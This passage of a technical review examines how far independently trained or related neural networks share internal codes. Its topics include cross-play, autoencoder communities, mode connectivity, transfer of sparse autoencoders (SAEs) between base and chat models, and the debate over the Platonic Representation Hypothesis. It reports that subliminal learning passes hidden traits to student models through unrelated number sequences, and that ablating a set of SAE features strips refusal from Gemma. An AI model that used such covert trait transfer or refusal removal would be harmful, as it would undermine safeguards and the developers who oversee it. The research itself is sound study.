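Forkel and colleagues proved that when the bonus is large enough, every starting point leads to the same strategy, which treats symmetric options alike. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate set of adjustable numbers for every situation an agent can face, which neural networks do not have. The shared strategy may also be poor. If showing the animal takes away 8 points, it can still leave a total of 2, but Alice learns to end the game for 1 point because Bob guesses too randomly for showing it to earn more. In Yokai, another cooperative game, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the bonus was so high that the agents learned almost nothing.

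Most of this research changes only the random seed, but independent teams would also write different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether that matters by training Other-Play agents to play Yokai using 22 implementations with different architectures and training details. Among the eleven implementations that produced competent agents, cross-play averaged 4.89 points between seeds of the same implementation and 4.85 between different implementations. In this game, at least, changing the seed was about as severe a test as changing the implementation.

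Large language models behave differently from agents trained by self-play. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, had 17 of them play Hanabi, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. The best scored about 15 points, well below what specialised agents score in self-play. But when two different models played in a team, their score was between what each achieved with copies of itself. None of the models had adapted to a particular partner. A plausible reason for the result is that they had learned from much the same human writing, and so already shared conventions for what a hint means.

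The components of a neural network are like the self-play agents in this respect. A reader trains only with the writers in its own network, so nothing penalises a code that a reader in a network trained from another seed would misread.

### Many encoders and many decoders

Training with many partners might discourage private codes. In *Shaping representation through communication*, Tieleman, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019) tested this with *autoencoders*. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short vector, and a decoder, which is trained to rebuild the image from that vector. The encoder acts as a sender and the decoder as a receiver, and they normally train only with each other. The researchers instead used several encoders and several decoders. At each training step, they drew one of each at random and adjusted that pair to reduce its error. The encoder had no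 information about which decoder would receive its vector.

Larger communities rebuilt the images less accurately, but their vectors made it easier for a linear classifier to recognise what an image showed. Similarities between objects in these vectors also more closely matched those in a table of human-assigned attributes, such as having whiskers or a seat. A control group of separate autoencoders did worse on both measures, so the benefit did not come from having more networks.

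Each encoder could still use its own code if its vectors revealed which encoder had produced them, because a decoder could then learn each code separately. To check for this, the researchers trained a classifier to identify the encoder from its vector. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on photographs of a hundred kinds of object (CIFAR-100).

| Encoders in the community | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
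|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| MNIST | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

As the community grew, the dialects nearly disappeared on the digits, but the classifier could still identify every encoder perfectly on the photographs. This result does not prove that the decoders used the identifying information, only that it was available to them. Tieleman and colleagues added a loss term that pushed the encoders towards vectors the classifier could not match to a particular encoder.

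They also found that scores varied less between seeds in larger communities, and explained this by the need for members to agree on a representation. But two communities with equal scores can still have different codes. A whole community's code, like a residual stream, can be rotated without affecting performance, so random pairing favours agreement within a community but doesn't push separate communities toward the same rotation.

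An experiment in the appendix of the Other-Play paper offers similar evidence. Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four Hanabi agents, in which every agent played with all the others in its population. Agents averaged about 23.5 points within their population and about 20 with agents from the other. The populations used colour hints in very different ways but still did well together because they seldom gave such hints, so the high score across populations does not show that they shared a code.

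### Whether the readers of a residual stream act like a community

Many components of a transformer read from its residual stream. In GPT-2 small, what a first-layer head writes is available to 132 heads in later layers and to all 12 MLPs. If several of them use that output, changing how it is encoded to improve one component's performance would disrupt the others. This may create some of the same pressure as a community of decoders, but that is an inference from the architecture that none of these experiments tested.

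The pressure may be weaker here because the readers stay the same throughout training, so each can adapt to each writer, and each has its own weights for picking out particular directions. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads in GPT-2 reach the mover head along one or two directions each, which is close to a private channel inside the shared stream. In this respect the stream is more like the CIFAR-100 communities, where a decoder could always identify the writer, than the large MNIST ones.

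Even strong pressure of this kind would not make separate networks use the same directions, because all the readers could work equally well with a rotated version of the whole stream. Having many readers could make a code less likely to change once training has settled on it. It could also lead to codes that make many properties easy to read, as it did in the communities of autoencoders. Networks trained from two different seeds would then encode more of the same information, but a sentiment probe trained on one would still fail on the other.

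### Copies that keep the same code

Two networks most reliably share a code when both start with it. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and colleagues (2020) tested whether two copies of a network stay compatible when trained separately. They trained a network for k steps, copied it, and finished training the copies on the same data in different random orders. They then mixed the two sets of final weights in varying proportions and measured the error of each mixture. The copies are *linearly mode connected* if the error does not rise along the straight line between their weights.

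Image classifiers became stable in this way early in training. Copies that shared a short initial period of training and then trained differently ended up linearly connected.

The two-layer linear network shows what this has to do with codes. If the two copies have layers W₁, W₂ and W₁′, W₂′, the network halfway between them computes

¼(W₂W₁ + W₂′W₁′ + W₂W₁′ + W₂′W₁)

The first two terms are the copies' own functions. In the other two, each copy's reader receives vectors from the other copy's writer, so averaging the weights includes cross-play. Suppose the interface is a single number, which one network writes with weight 3 and reads with weight 1, while the other uses −3 and −1. Both networks multiply their input by 3. The two crossed terms are −3 each, so they cancel the first two, and the average network always outputs zero.

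A straight path with no rise in error is therefore good evidence of compatible codes, at least in this simple case. A rise is weaker evidence of a real difference, because reordering the neurons of one copy can also cause it. The result also fits the massive activations in Pythia-410m, which kept the same coordinates from early in training. If training fixes the code early, copies made later start with it, and the order of the remaining data does little to change it.

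### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a consequence of shared weights that they named *subliminal learning*. They gave a language model a preference, such as a fondness for a certain animal, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then removed any explicit reference to the animal and trained a second model on the numbers. If both models came from the same base model, the second acquired the preference too, although the numbers had no apparent connection with animals.

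Their explanation relies on the shared starting weights. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's training then changes them by a small amount Δ. On an input x, the teacher's output changes by about J(x)Δ, where the matrix J(x) gives the effect of each weight on the output. If the student takes a small gradient step to match that output, its weights move in the direction of J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. How far this movement points along the teacher's change depends on

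Δᵀ J(x)ᵀJ(x) Δ = ‖J(x)Δ‖²

which is never negative. So copying the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or at right angles to that change, but never away. If the student starts from other weights, its own matrix takes the place of J(x)ᵀ, and the guarantee disappears.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reviews two findings from later work on what carries the trait inside the models. First, most of the effect comes from the few positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Second, when a written instruction gives the teacher its trait, the instruction acts much like a steering vector, and the student learns a vector aligned with it. A steering vector works only in the code it was made for, which would help explain why a common ancestor matters.

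*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) went further and argued that shared starting weights are required. On this view, the link between a trait and the numbers is essentially random, and models that start differently would not be expected to develop the same link. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that this claim is too strong. They trained students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, then compared how likely each student was to name that animal with how likely a control trained on neutral numbers was to do so. The table gives the share of students with a higher probability than every control, and the median gain among those students in percentage points.

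| What the two base models share | Pythia: share | Pythia: gain | OLMo: share | OLMo: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Training data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

"Training data" here means the order of the data for Pythia, whose models all saw the same texts, and the collection of texts for OLMo. Some transfer occurred in every case, and also between Pythia and OLMo. Transfer was much stronger in Pythia when models shared starting weights, but sharing them gave no advantage alone in OLMo. Starting from the same finished base model helped most in both families, as one would expect if the whole of pretraining shapes the code.

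Transfer between unrelated models may rely on features that all models share. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These random numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of one model in Pythia, and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Part of the signal is therefore visible in how often the teacher uses each number, though this test did not show how much of that part transfers between unrelated models.

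They also trained students directly on the teacher's probabilities for the next token. A shared base model then gave no consistent advantage, and in 13 of 30 pairings a teacher with a different base model passed on more than a teacher with the same base model as the student. But those probabilities include the probability of the animal's name, which means the same thing in both models. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one, while some transfer remained between copies of the same model. Other words related to the animal may account for the remaining transfer.

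Tang and colleagues also found a problem with PolyPythia, a set of Pythia models that differ in their random seeds. Some of these models were supposed to differ only in their starting weights but turned out to have the same ones, so Tang and colleagues had to train their own. Any earlier comparison that used those models to test the effect of starting weights was therefore invalid.

### Tools built on a base model

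The commonest case of inheritance is *fine-tuning*, in which a developer trains a finished base model further, for example to follow instructions in a chat. Training starts with a working convention, and the loss gives the components no reason to move to another one. A tool built on the base model should therefore keep working on its descendants. (Between unrelated models, researchers have to fit a map first.)

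Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, confirmed this for Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model. They replaced the chat model's activations in a middle layer with an SAE's approximation and measured how well the model still predicted text. An SAE trained on the base model did almost as well as one trained on the chat model. In Gemma 2 2B, the same substitution raised the loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model, according to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024). The SAE lost a good deal of information in both models, but hardly more in the chat model, which it wasn't trained on.

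Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the text. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and measured the share of variation in activations that the SAEs failed to reproduce. Switching the base model's input from web text to chats raised this share by about 5%, and also switching to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%. Much of the apparent change in the model's internal code therefore comes from the change in text.

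Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its answers, also leaves the dictionary largely intact. *SAEPO* (2026) applied an SAE for a Qwen3 base model to versions trained this way on mathematics and programming. Of the 1,000 features most often active in the base model, 94.3% to 97.1% were still among the top 1,000 afterwards. OpenAI researchers relied on the same stability in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the GPT-4o base model and used it on later versions without a map.

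SAEs do not always transfer. Kissane and colleagues found that they failed to transfer between the base and chat versions of the first Gemma 2B, whose weights differed unusually much. In the models where transfer did work, it still failed on a few tokens with extremely large activations, mostly the start-of-text marker and line breaks. These were fewer than 1% of tokens, but they caused errors further on. Training the SAE on another 5 million tokens solved the problem, compared with the 800 million needed to train one from scratch. Transfer can also depend on depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a language model that does not write strictly from left to right, and found that base SAEs transferred at five depths but not in the deepest layer tested.

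Single directions also survive fine-tuning, though their role may change. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) traced backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops to reconsider, to a direction that already existed in its base model. Refusal carries over less completely. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a base sparse autoencoder (SAE) reproduced a Gemma chat model's refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.98 for an SAE trained further on chats.

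Galichin and colleagues asked which dictionary entries make up the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B. They took the 64 entries of a base SAE whose activity in the chat model increased most on harmful requests. The best combination of these entries had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, yet removing this combination cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as removing the full direction did. Adding it made the model refuse only about half of harmless requests. When they chose the 64 entries by their activity in the base model, removal left about 70% of the answers safe. Only five entries were on both lists. A researcher can therefore reuse the base model's dictionary for the chat model, but has to check again when each entry is active.

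Fine-tuning may also create features that a base dictionary lacks. Researchers look for them with *crosscoders*, which are SAEs trained on two models at once that give each feature a separate direction in each model. A feature looks new if its direction in the base model has almost no length. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) warns that the usual sparsity penalty can shrink this direction to zero even when the base model has the feature, which makes fine-tuning appear to create more features than it does. The paper tests each candidate by measuring how well the chat model's direction helps to reconstruct the base model's activations. A base SAE is most likely to miss the features that still look new after this test.

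## Measuring sameness, and whether larger models converge

A chat model shares most of its internal conventions with its base model because it started as a copy. Networks without a common ancestor are harder to compare. Subtracting one network's activations from the other's doesn't work, because even a rotated copy of the same network would look different. Researchers therefore use scores that ignore certain kinds of difference, so two representations that count as the same can still differ in the ways the score ignores. Much of the recent disagreement over whether large models converge is about which differences to ignore.

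### Five scores and what each one ignores

To compare two layers, a researcher runs the same n inputs through both networks and records each layer's activations in a table with one row per input and one column per neuron or coordinate. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) reviews more than thirty scores for comparing such tables. It classifies each score by the changes that don't affect it, such as reordering the columns, rotating the rows, rescaling everything, or applying any invertible linear map. A reader needs only five scores to follow the debate about whether larger models converge.

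*Neuron matching* pairs each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other so that their activations correlate as strongly as possible, then averages the correlations. *Procrustes distance* is the distance that remains between the two tables after one is rotated or reflected to fit the other as closely as possible. *Linear regression* predicts one network's activations as a linear function of the other's, and is scored by R², the share of the variation that the prediction captures.

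*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) never compares vectors from different networks directly. Within each network it subtracts the mean activation vector and computes the inner product of every pair of inputs, which gives an n × n table K. It then compares the two tables:

CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

Here ⟨K, K′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The score is 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other.

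*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* (mKNN) finds the k inputs closest to each input i in both networks, N(i) and N′(i), and averages the share that the two lists have in common:

mKNN = (1/n) Σ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

| Score | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|
| Neuron matching | The order of the neurons, and each neuron's scale and average |
| Procrustes distance | Any rotation or reflection |
| Linear regression | Any invertible linear change to the network that makes the prediction, but only rotation, reflection, shift and uniform scaling of the other |
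| CKA | Rotation, reflection, shift and uniform scaling |
| mKNN | Any change that leaves every input with the same k neighbours |

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents four inputs as (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), the corners of a rectangle. In a second network, these points are rotated by 45 degrees, to roughly (1.4, 2.8), (2.8, 1.4), (−2.8, −1.4) and (−1.4, −2.8). In a third, the first neuron's values are the same as in the original but the second's are multiplied by 4, which gives (3, 4), (3, −4), (−3, 4) and (−3, −4). The table compares both with the original.

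| Score | Rotated copy | Stretched copy |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron matching | 0.63 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is identical) | 0 | 6 |
| Linear regression (R²) | 1 | 1 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.58 |
| mKNN with k = 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neuron matching scores the rotated copy as different because each of its neurons mixes the two original ones. CKA scores it as identical because rotation preserves every inner product. The results reverse for the stretched copy, which neuron matching scores as identical and CKA scores as different. Each point's nearest neighbour was originally across the rectangle's short side, but stretching makes that side the longer one, so every point has a new nearest neighbour and mKNN drops to zero.

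The right similarity score depends on which part of the network is being compared. Neuron matching suits MLP neurons, which can be reordered but not rotated without changing what the network computes, while CKA or Procrustes distance suits a residual stream. A score that ignores too many differences is useless. Klabunde and colleagues report that Simon Kornblith and colleagues objected to scores that ignore every invertible linear map, because such scores treat any two full-rank activation matrices as the same when a layer has more coordinates than there are test inputs.

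### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives and data, even different kinds of data, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave. In this analogy, images and texts are like shadows of one world, and better models recover more of that world.

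Huh and colleagues draw part of their evidence from 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training sets. They grouped the models by performance on a range of vision tasks and measured neighbour overlap within each group. The models that solved more tasks resembled one another more.

They also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the images to one model and the captions to the other, and checked whether images that were neighbours in the first model had captions that were neighbours in the second. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. More detailed captions also increased the match. Language models that matched the vision model DINOv2 more closely scored higher on tests of common sense and mathematics.

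But the highest overlap was only 0.16. Chance gives about 0.01, and identical representations give 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

They suggest three causes of convergence. Training a model on more tasks leaves fewer suitable representations, since one representation has to serve them all. A larger model is more likely to reach the best solution, which a small one may be unable to express. And networks are biased toward simple solutions, more strongly as they grow, which would stop a large model from using its extra capacity for an unusual code. The argument depends heavily on this last cause, because the theorems by Theiss and colleagues show that extra width on its own allows more codes.

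Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world where the hypothesis is exactly true. The world consists of discrete events, and both images and captions record each event without losing any information. Here a contrastive learner has to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Under mild conditions, its best embedding f satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

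where P(a, b) is the probability that observations a and b occur together, and c is a constant. Because each image corresponds to exactly one caption, these probabilities are the same for images and text. The two learners therefore end up with the same inner products, apart from the constant.

Real captions leave out much of the image, and Huh and colleagues point out that an image could hardly express a belief in the freedom of speech. They expect agreement to rise only as far as the two inputs' shared information allows. Even in the ideal world, two models with equal inner products can differ by a rotation of all their vectors. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) explicitly allows for such differences by restating the hypothesis as convergence to one representation "up to some transform".

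### Scores that rise with size alone

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked what these scores would be for unrelated representations. CKA would not be zero. If we shuffle which of the four points belongs to which input, the average CKA with the original is still 0.41 for the rotated copy and 0.50 for the stretched copy. The stretched copy's actual score of 0.58 is therefore barely better than chance.

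Gröger and colleagues prove that the chance level of CKA is of order d/n for a layer of width d and n inputs. In the comparison by Huh and colleagues, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the chance level was considerably higher for the wider models. The chance level of mKNN is k/(n − 1), because each input on one network's list of k nearest neighbours has that probability of also being on an unrelated network's list. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is just under 0.01, whatever the width.

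Depth inflates the scores too. Researchers seldom know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 32-layer model with a 24-layer one gives 768 chances of a lucky match. Gröger and colleagues prove that the resulting bias is at most of order √(log M) for M pairs of layers. In simulations with random activations, the best CKA was clearly higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Since larger models are usually wider and deeper, their scores can rise even if the models aren't converging.

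Their remedy is *null calibration*. They shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, repeat the entire analysis, including the search for the best layers, and do this many times. Let τ be the score that about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. An observed score s then becomes

max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

so a result no better than shuffling counts as 0, and a perfect one still counts as 1.

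Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for mKNN it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that considers only nearby points showed no alignment after calibration, which means the models matched in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart they are.

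Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. This is more a refinement of the Platonic version than a refutation, since models with the same full geometry would also have the same neighbours. They caution that calibration can show whether there is evidence for convergence but can't prove it, because similarity has no true scale to measure against.

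### How near the neighbours are

In a set of 1,024 Wikipedia images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be nothing like it, because the set contains no closer match. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the overlap persists when closer matches are available. They kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for their neighbours among a million image–caption pairs, and then among 15 million.

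With DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 in the largest set, and the overlap of the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Both models had closer matches in that set, but different ones. The nearest neighbour of a car may be a car in the same pose in a vision model, and a caption about the same make of car in a language model.

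The chance level also falls as the set grows, but correcting for it barely changed these results. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same large sets, so a large set does not by itself make the measure collapse.

When k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, was kept at 1% of the set's size, the overlap between vision and language stayed about the same as the set grew. Koepke and colleagues use this result to argue against the Aristotelian hypothesis. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, but in the set of 15 million, the nearest 1% would be 150,000 images. They interpret the "local" agreement that survived calibration as agreement on broad categories.

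Whether the match improved with capability also depended on this proportion. With a million pairs, stronger language models no longer matched DINOv2 better on the ten nearest neighbours, but they still did on the nearest 1%.

Koepke and colleagues then returned to the original 1,024 pairs and tested 55 language models, many of them newer. They fitted a line relating capability to overlap with vision models, using the language models that Huh and colleagues had tested, and extended it to newer, stronger ones. When they measured capability by benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the newer models' overlap worse than guessing their average. When they used the benchmarks closest to predicting text, the trend partly continued. The overlap with vision may have levelled off, though these comparisons held the vision models fixed.

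Another experiment relaxed the assumption that each image has exactly one caption. Using more captions per image, or more images per caption, lowered the overlap even when the researchers counted any caption of the right image as a match. Koepke and colleagues treat this as a flaw in mKNN, since it gives two models a lower score just because one kind of data is denser.

Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet photographs with captions of up to 500 words to find out what vision and language models share. They compared CKA with *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. CKA between vision and language models reached 83% to 92% of its value between two vision models, but RSA reached only 51% to 58%. The difference arises because a few large directions dominate CKA. With only the three largest directions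 in each model, RSA was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Captions longer than 100 to 250 words brought no further improvement.

Missing detail in the captions does not fully explain the gap between vision and language models. The two kinds of model also arrange details differently, and each kind does so consistently. Six language models ordered the captions within a single ImageNet class almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. However, the distinction between shared categories and unshared details is not sharp. Within a class, agreement between vision and language models reached 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision models, a higher percentage than over the whole set.

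### Which inputs are related, and by how much

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection to the Aristotelian hypothesis. mKNN, the score that kept its trend, is local and ignores distances, while CKA and Procrustes distance are global and depend on them. Comparing these scores changes two things at once, so the result might be due entirely to the use of distances and not to whether a score is local or global.

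To separate the two, they needed a global score that ignores distances. They used the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n points with the smallest total length. For the rectangle of four points, the tree consists of the two short sides and either long side. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees.

You et al. calculated this overlap for 204 pairs of vision and language models and calibrated it with 500 shuffles. It generally grew with model size, as mKNN did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. They concluded that the models' global structure is converging as well.

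They then made distances count. After putting both models on a common scale, they multiplied each shared link by the weight

exp(−|log d − log d′| / τ)

where d and d′ are its lengths in the two models and τ sets the tolerance. (This τ has nothing to do with the calibration threshold.) The table gives the share of the original calibrated scores that remained.

| Tolerance τ | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap that remains | Tree overlap that remains |
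|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Stricter weights lower the score between any two models that are not identical, so the drop is expected. The score's increase with model size also weakened as the tolerance shrank, for both neighbours and trees, which is more informative. The same pattern appeared in 143 pairs of video and language models. This evidence suggests that larger models agree more on which inputs belong together, but it is much less clear that they agree more on the distances between them.

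### Ordering the criteria by strength

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the four studies reach conflicting conclusions because they apply different criteria. One criterion is stronger than another if any two models that meet the first must also meet the second. These criteria form a *lattice*, a partial order in which some criteria can't be ranked against each other. The table lists the relevant ones from strongest to weakest.

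| What two models must agree on | Where it comes up |
|---|---|
| All distances | The idealised world of Huh and colleagues |
| All distances, up to a common factor | CKA, in Gröger and colleagues |
| The order of all distances | RSA, in Koepke and colleagues |
| The links of the minimum spanning tree | You and colleagues |
| The k nearest neighbours of each input | mKNN, in all four studies |

The last two are side by side in the lattice because agreement on either one does not guarantee agreement on the other. The main evidence for the Platonic hypothesis comes from the bottom of the order, although the hypothesis is a claim about the top.

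A mathematical order does not show why the scores differ for real models, so Shi and colleagues repeated parts of each study. For the argument about larger test sets, they measured the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. Between vision and language models, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set grew, or by about a third with each doubling. The drop per doubling was about 14% between pairs of vision models and less than 1% between copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds.

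The scores were nearly stable when k stayed in proportion to the size of the set. Shi and colleagues conclude that the collapse comes at least partly from testing at a finer scale. Koepke and colleagues had already given much the same explanation, and the scores of two models that agreed at every scale would not have collapsed, so this conclusion does not change the interpretation much. For a reader interested in seeds, the most important result is that retrained copies of a Pythia language model agree on close neighbours more than a vision model and a language model do.

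The evidence from spanning trees overlaps heavily with the evidence from neighbours. When no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. In the models that Shi and colleagues tested, they made up about 85% of each tree and 88% of the links that two trees shared. The remaining links, which carry the global information, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but this agreement was not shown to grow with model size. Trees therefore provide much weaker evidence for global convergence than their correlation of 0.968 with mKNN suggests, because the two scores mostly measure the same thing.

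### When the correction removes the trend

The most consequential reply concerns calibration. The chance level of CKA depends on a layer's *effective dimension*, which is the number of directions over which its activations really spread. Shi and colleagues give the exact average under shuffling as

√(D · D′) / (n − 1)

where D and D′ are the effective dimensions of the two layers. These vary from layer to layer. When researchers calibrate the best score over all layers, the threshold follows the pair of layers with the highest chance level, even if the best real match is elsewhere.

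Suppose a small model's best CKA is 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger model's is 0.34 with a threshold of 0.28. The calibrated scores are 0.10/0.80 = 0.125 for the small model and 0.06/0.72 = 0.083 for the larger one, so calibration reverses their order. This cannot easily happen with mKNN, because its chance level is the same for every layer of every model.

Shi and colleagues checked four families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between model size and the best CKA with vision models, averaged over the vision models.

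| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the threshold grew at least as fast as the raw score, but the trend remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance at the middle or end of the model, the trend of calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four families. The loss of the CKA trend was the main evidence for restricting convergence to neighbourhoods, but it may therefore result from the procedure, and Shi and colleagues leave open whether models converge globally.

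The trends within these language model families are also weak evidence that larger models converge. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to what Shi and colleagues had predicted. For the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the correlations with model size were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN under the preprocessing that Huh and colleagues used, which normalises activations and clips extreme ones. With normalisation alone, they were −1.00 and −0.92. In that family, even the growth of neighbour overlap, which all sides had accepted at the original scale, depended on the preprocessing.

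Shi and colleagues tested whether a single increasing function could turn one model's distances into another's, which would mean that both models order the distances the same way. They fitted such functions to 136 pairs of vision and language models. Beyond a simple rescaling and shift, the functions explained at most about 0.1% of the mismatch, so the models disagreed about which inputs are closer together, not just about the scale of the distances.

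### How training decides which criteria two runs meet

The models compared so far were already trained and differed in many respects. Shi and colleagues also trained pairs of networks to see which criteria repeated runs meet reliably. They began with linear autoencoders, which have the same freedom as the two-layer linear network. When they used plain gradient descent from ordinary starting weights, none of the 48 pairs of runs met their standard for neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size. With weight decay or small starting weights, the runs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples.

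Weight decay helped, as the results of Braun and colleagues on minimum-norm solutions would suggest. Image classifiers depended on it less. With 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, although Shi and colleagues had predicted unreliable agreement.

The training objective also matters. Shi and colleagues prove for a simplified model that two common contrastive objectives produce the same order of distances but different distances. The image networks they trained with the two objectives on 500,000 images agreed less than this, and all 64 pairs failed their standard for neighbours. Networks trained with different objectives can therefore differ in more than the scale of their distances, at least with that amount of data.

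### Similar representations and interchangeable parts

Suppose a later component in the original four-point network reads the sign of the second neuron, which separates (3, 1) and (−3, 1) from the other two points. In the rotated copy, the second neuron is positive for the first two inputs and negative for the last two, so the same component is wrong for half of the inputs, even though CKA and mKNN are both 1.

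The stretched copy is the opposite case. Its CKA is close to chance and its neighbour overlap is 0, but every sign is unchanged, so the reader makes no mistakes. A high similarity score is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for one network's reader to use another's signal. The scores are designed to be unaffected by rotation, but rotation can change the reader's output.

This limits what any outcome of the dispute could mean for interfaces. Even if the Platonic hypothesis were entirely correct and every pair of large models had a CKA of 1, their codes could still be as mutually unintelligible as two signaling systems with different labels. But one rotation, combined with a shift and a change of scale, could translate between them. Shared neighbours guarantee less, because two models can agree on every neighbour without any linear map between their activations. Klabunde and colleagues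 also warn that models can have similar internal representations but different outputs, or the reverse.

Drawing on the philosophy of mind, Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that what an internal state represents depends partly on the later components that use it, so correlated activations in two models cannot establish that the states have the same content. A direct test has to include those later components, for example by *stitching*, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a fitted map and measures how well the combined network performs.

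## Neurons and features across independently trained networks

Two networks can have a perfect similarity score even though neither could use the other's activations directly. To find out how much of their internal code is the same, researchers have to compare individual units. The result depends on how much they may adjust one network first. The strictest test matches neurons one to one and allows only reordering, while the loosest joins the two networks through a freely fitted linear layer.

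### Neurons that recur across seeds

An MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so neurons are more likely than residual stream coordinates to mean the same thing in two networks. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, using five GPT-2 small models and five GPT-2 medium models. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and, for each neuron in one model, found the neuron in each of the other four models of that size whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

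The best of many thousands of correlations is bound to be fairly high. As a baseline, they multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which acts roughly like a random rotation, and searched for the best match among the resulting mixtures. The *excess correlation* of neuron i is

(1/4) Σ (max ρᵢⱼ − max ρ̃ᵢⱼ)

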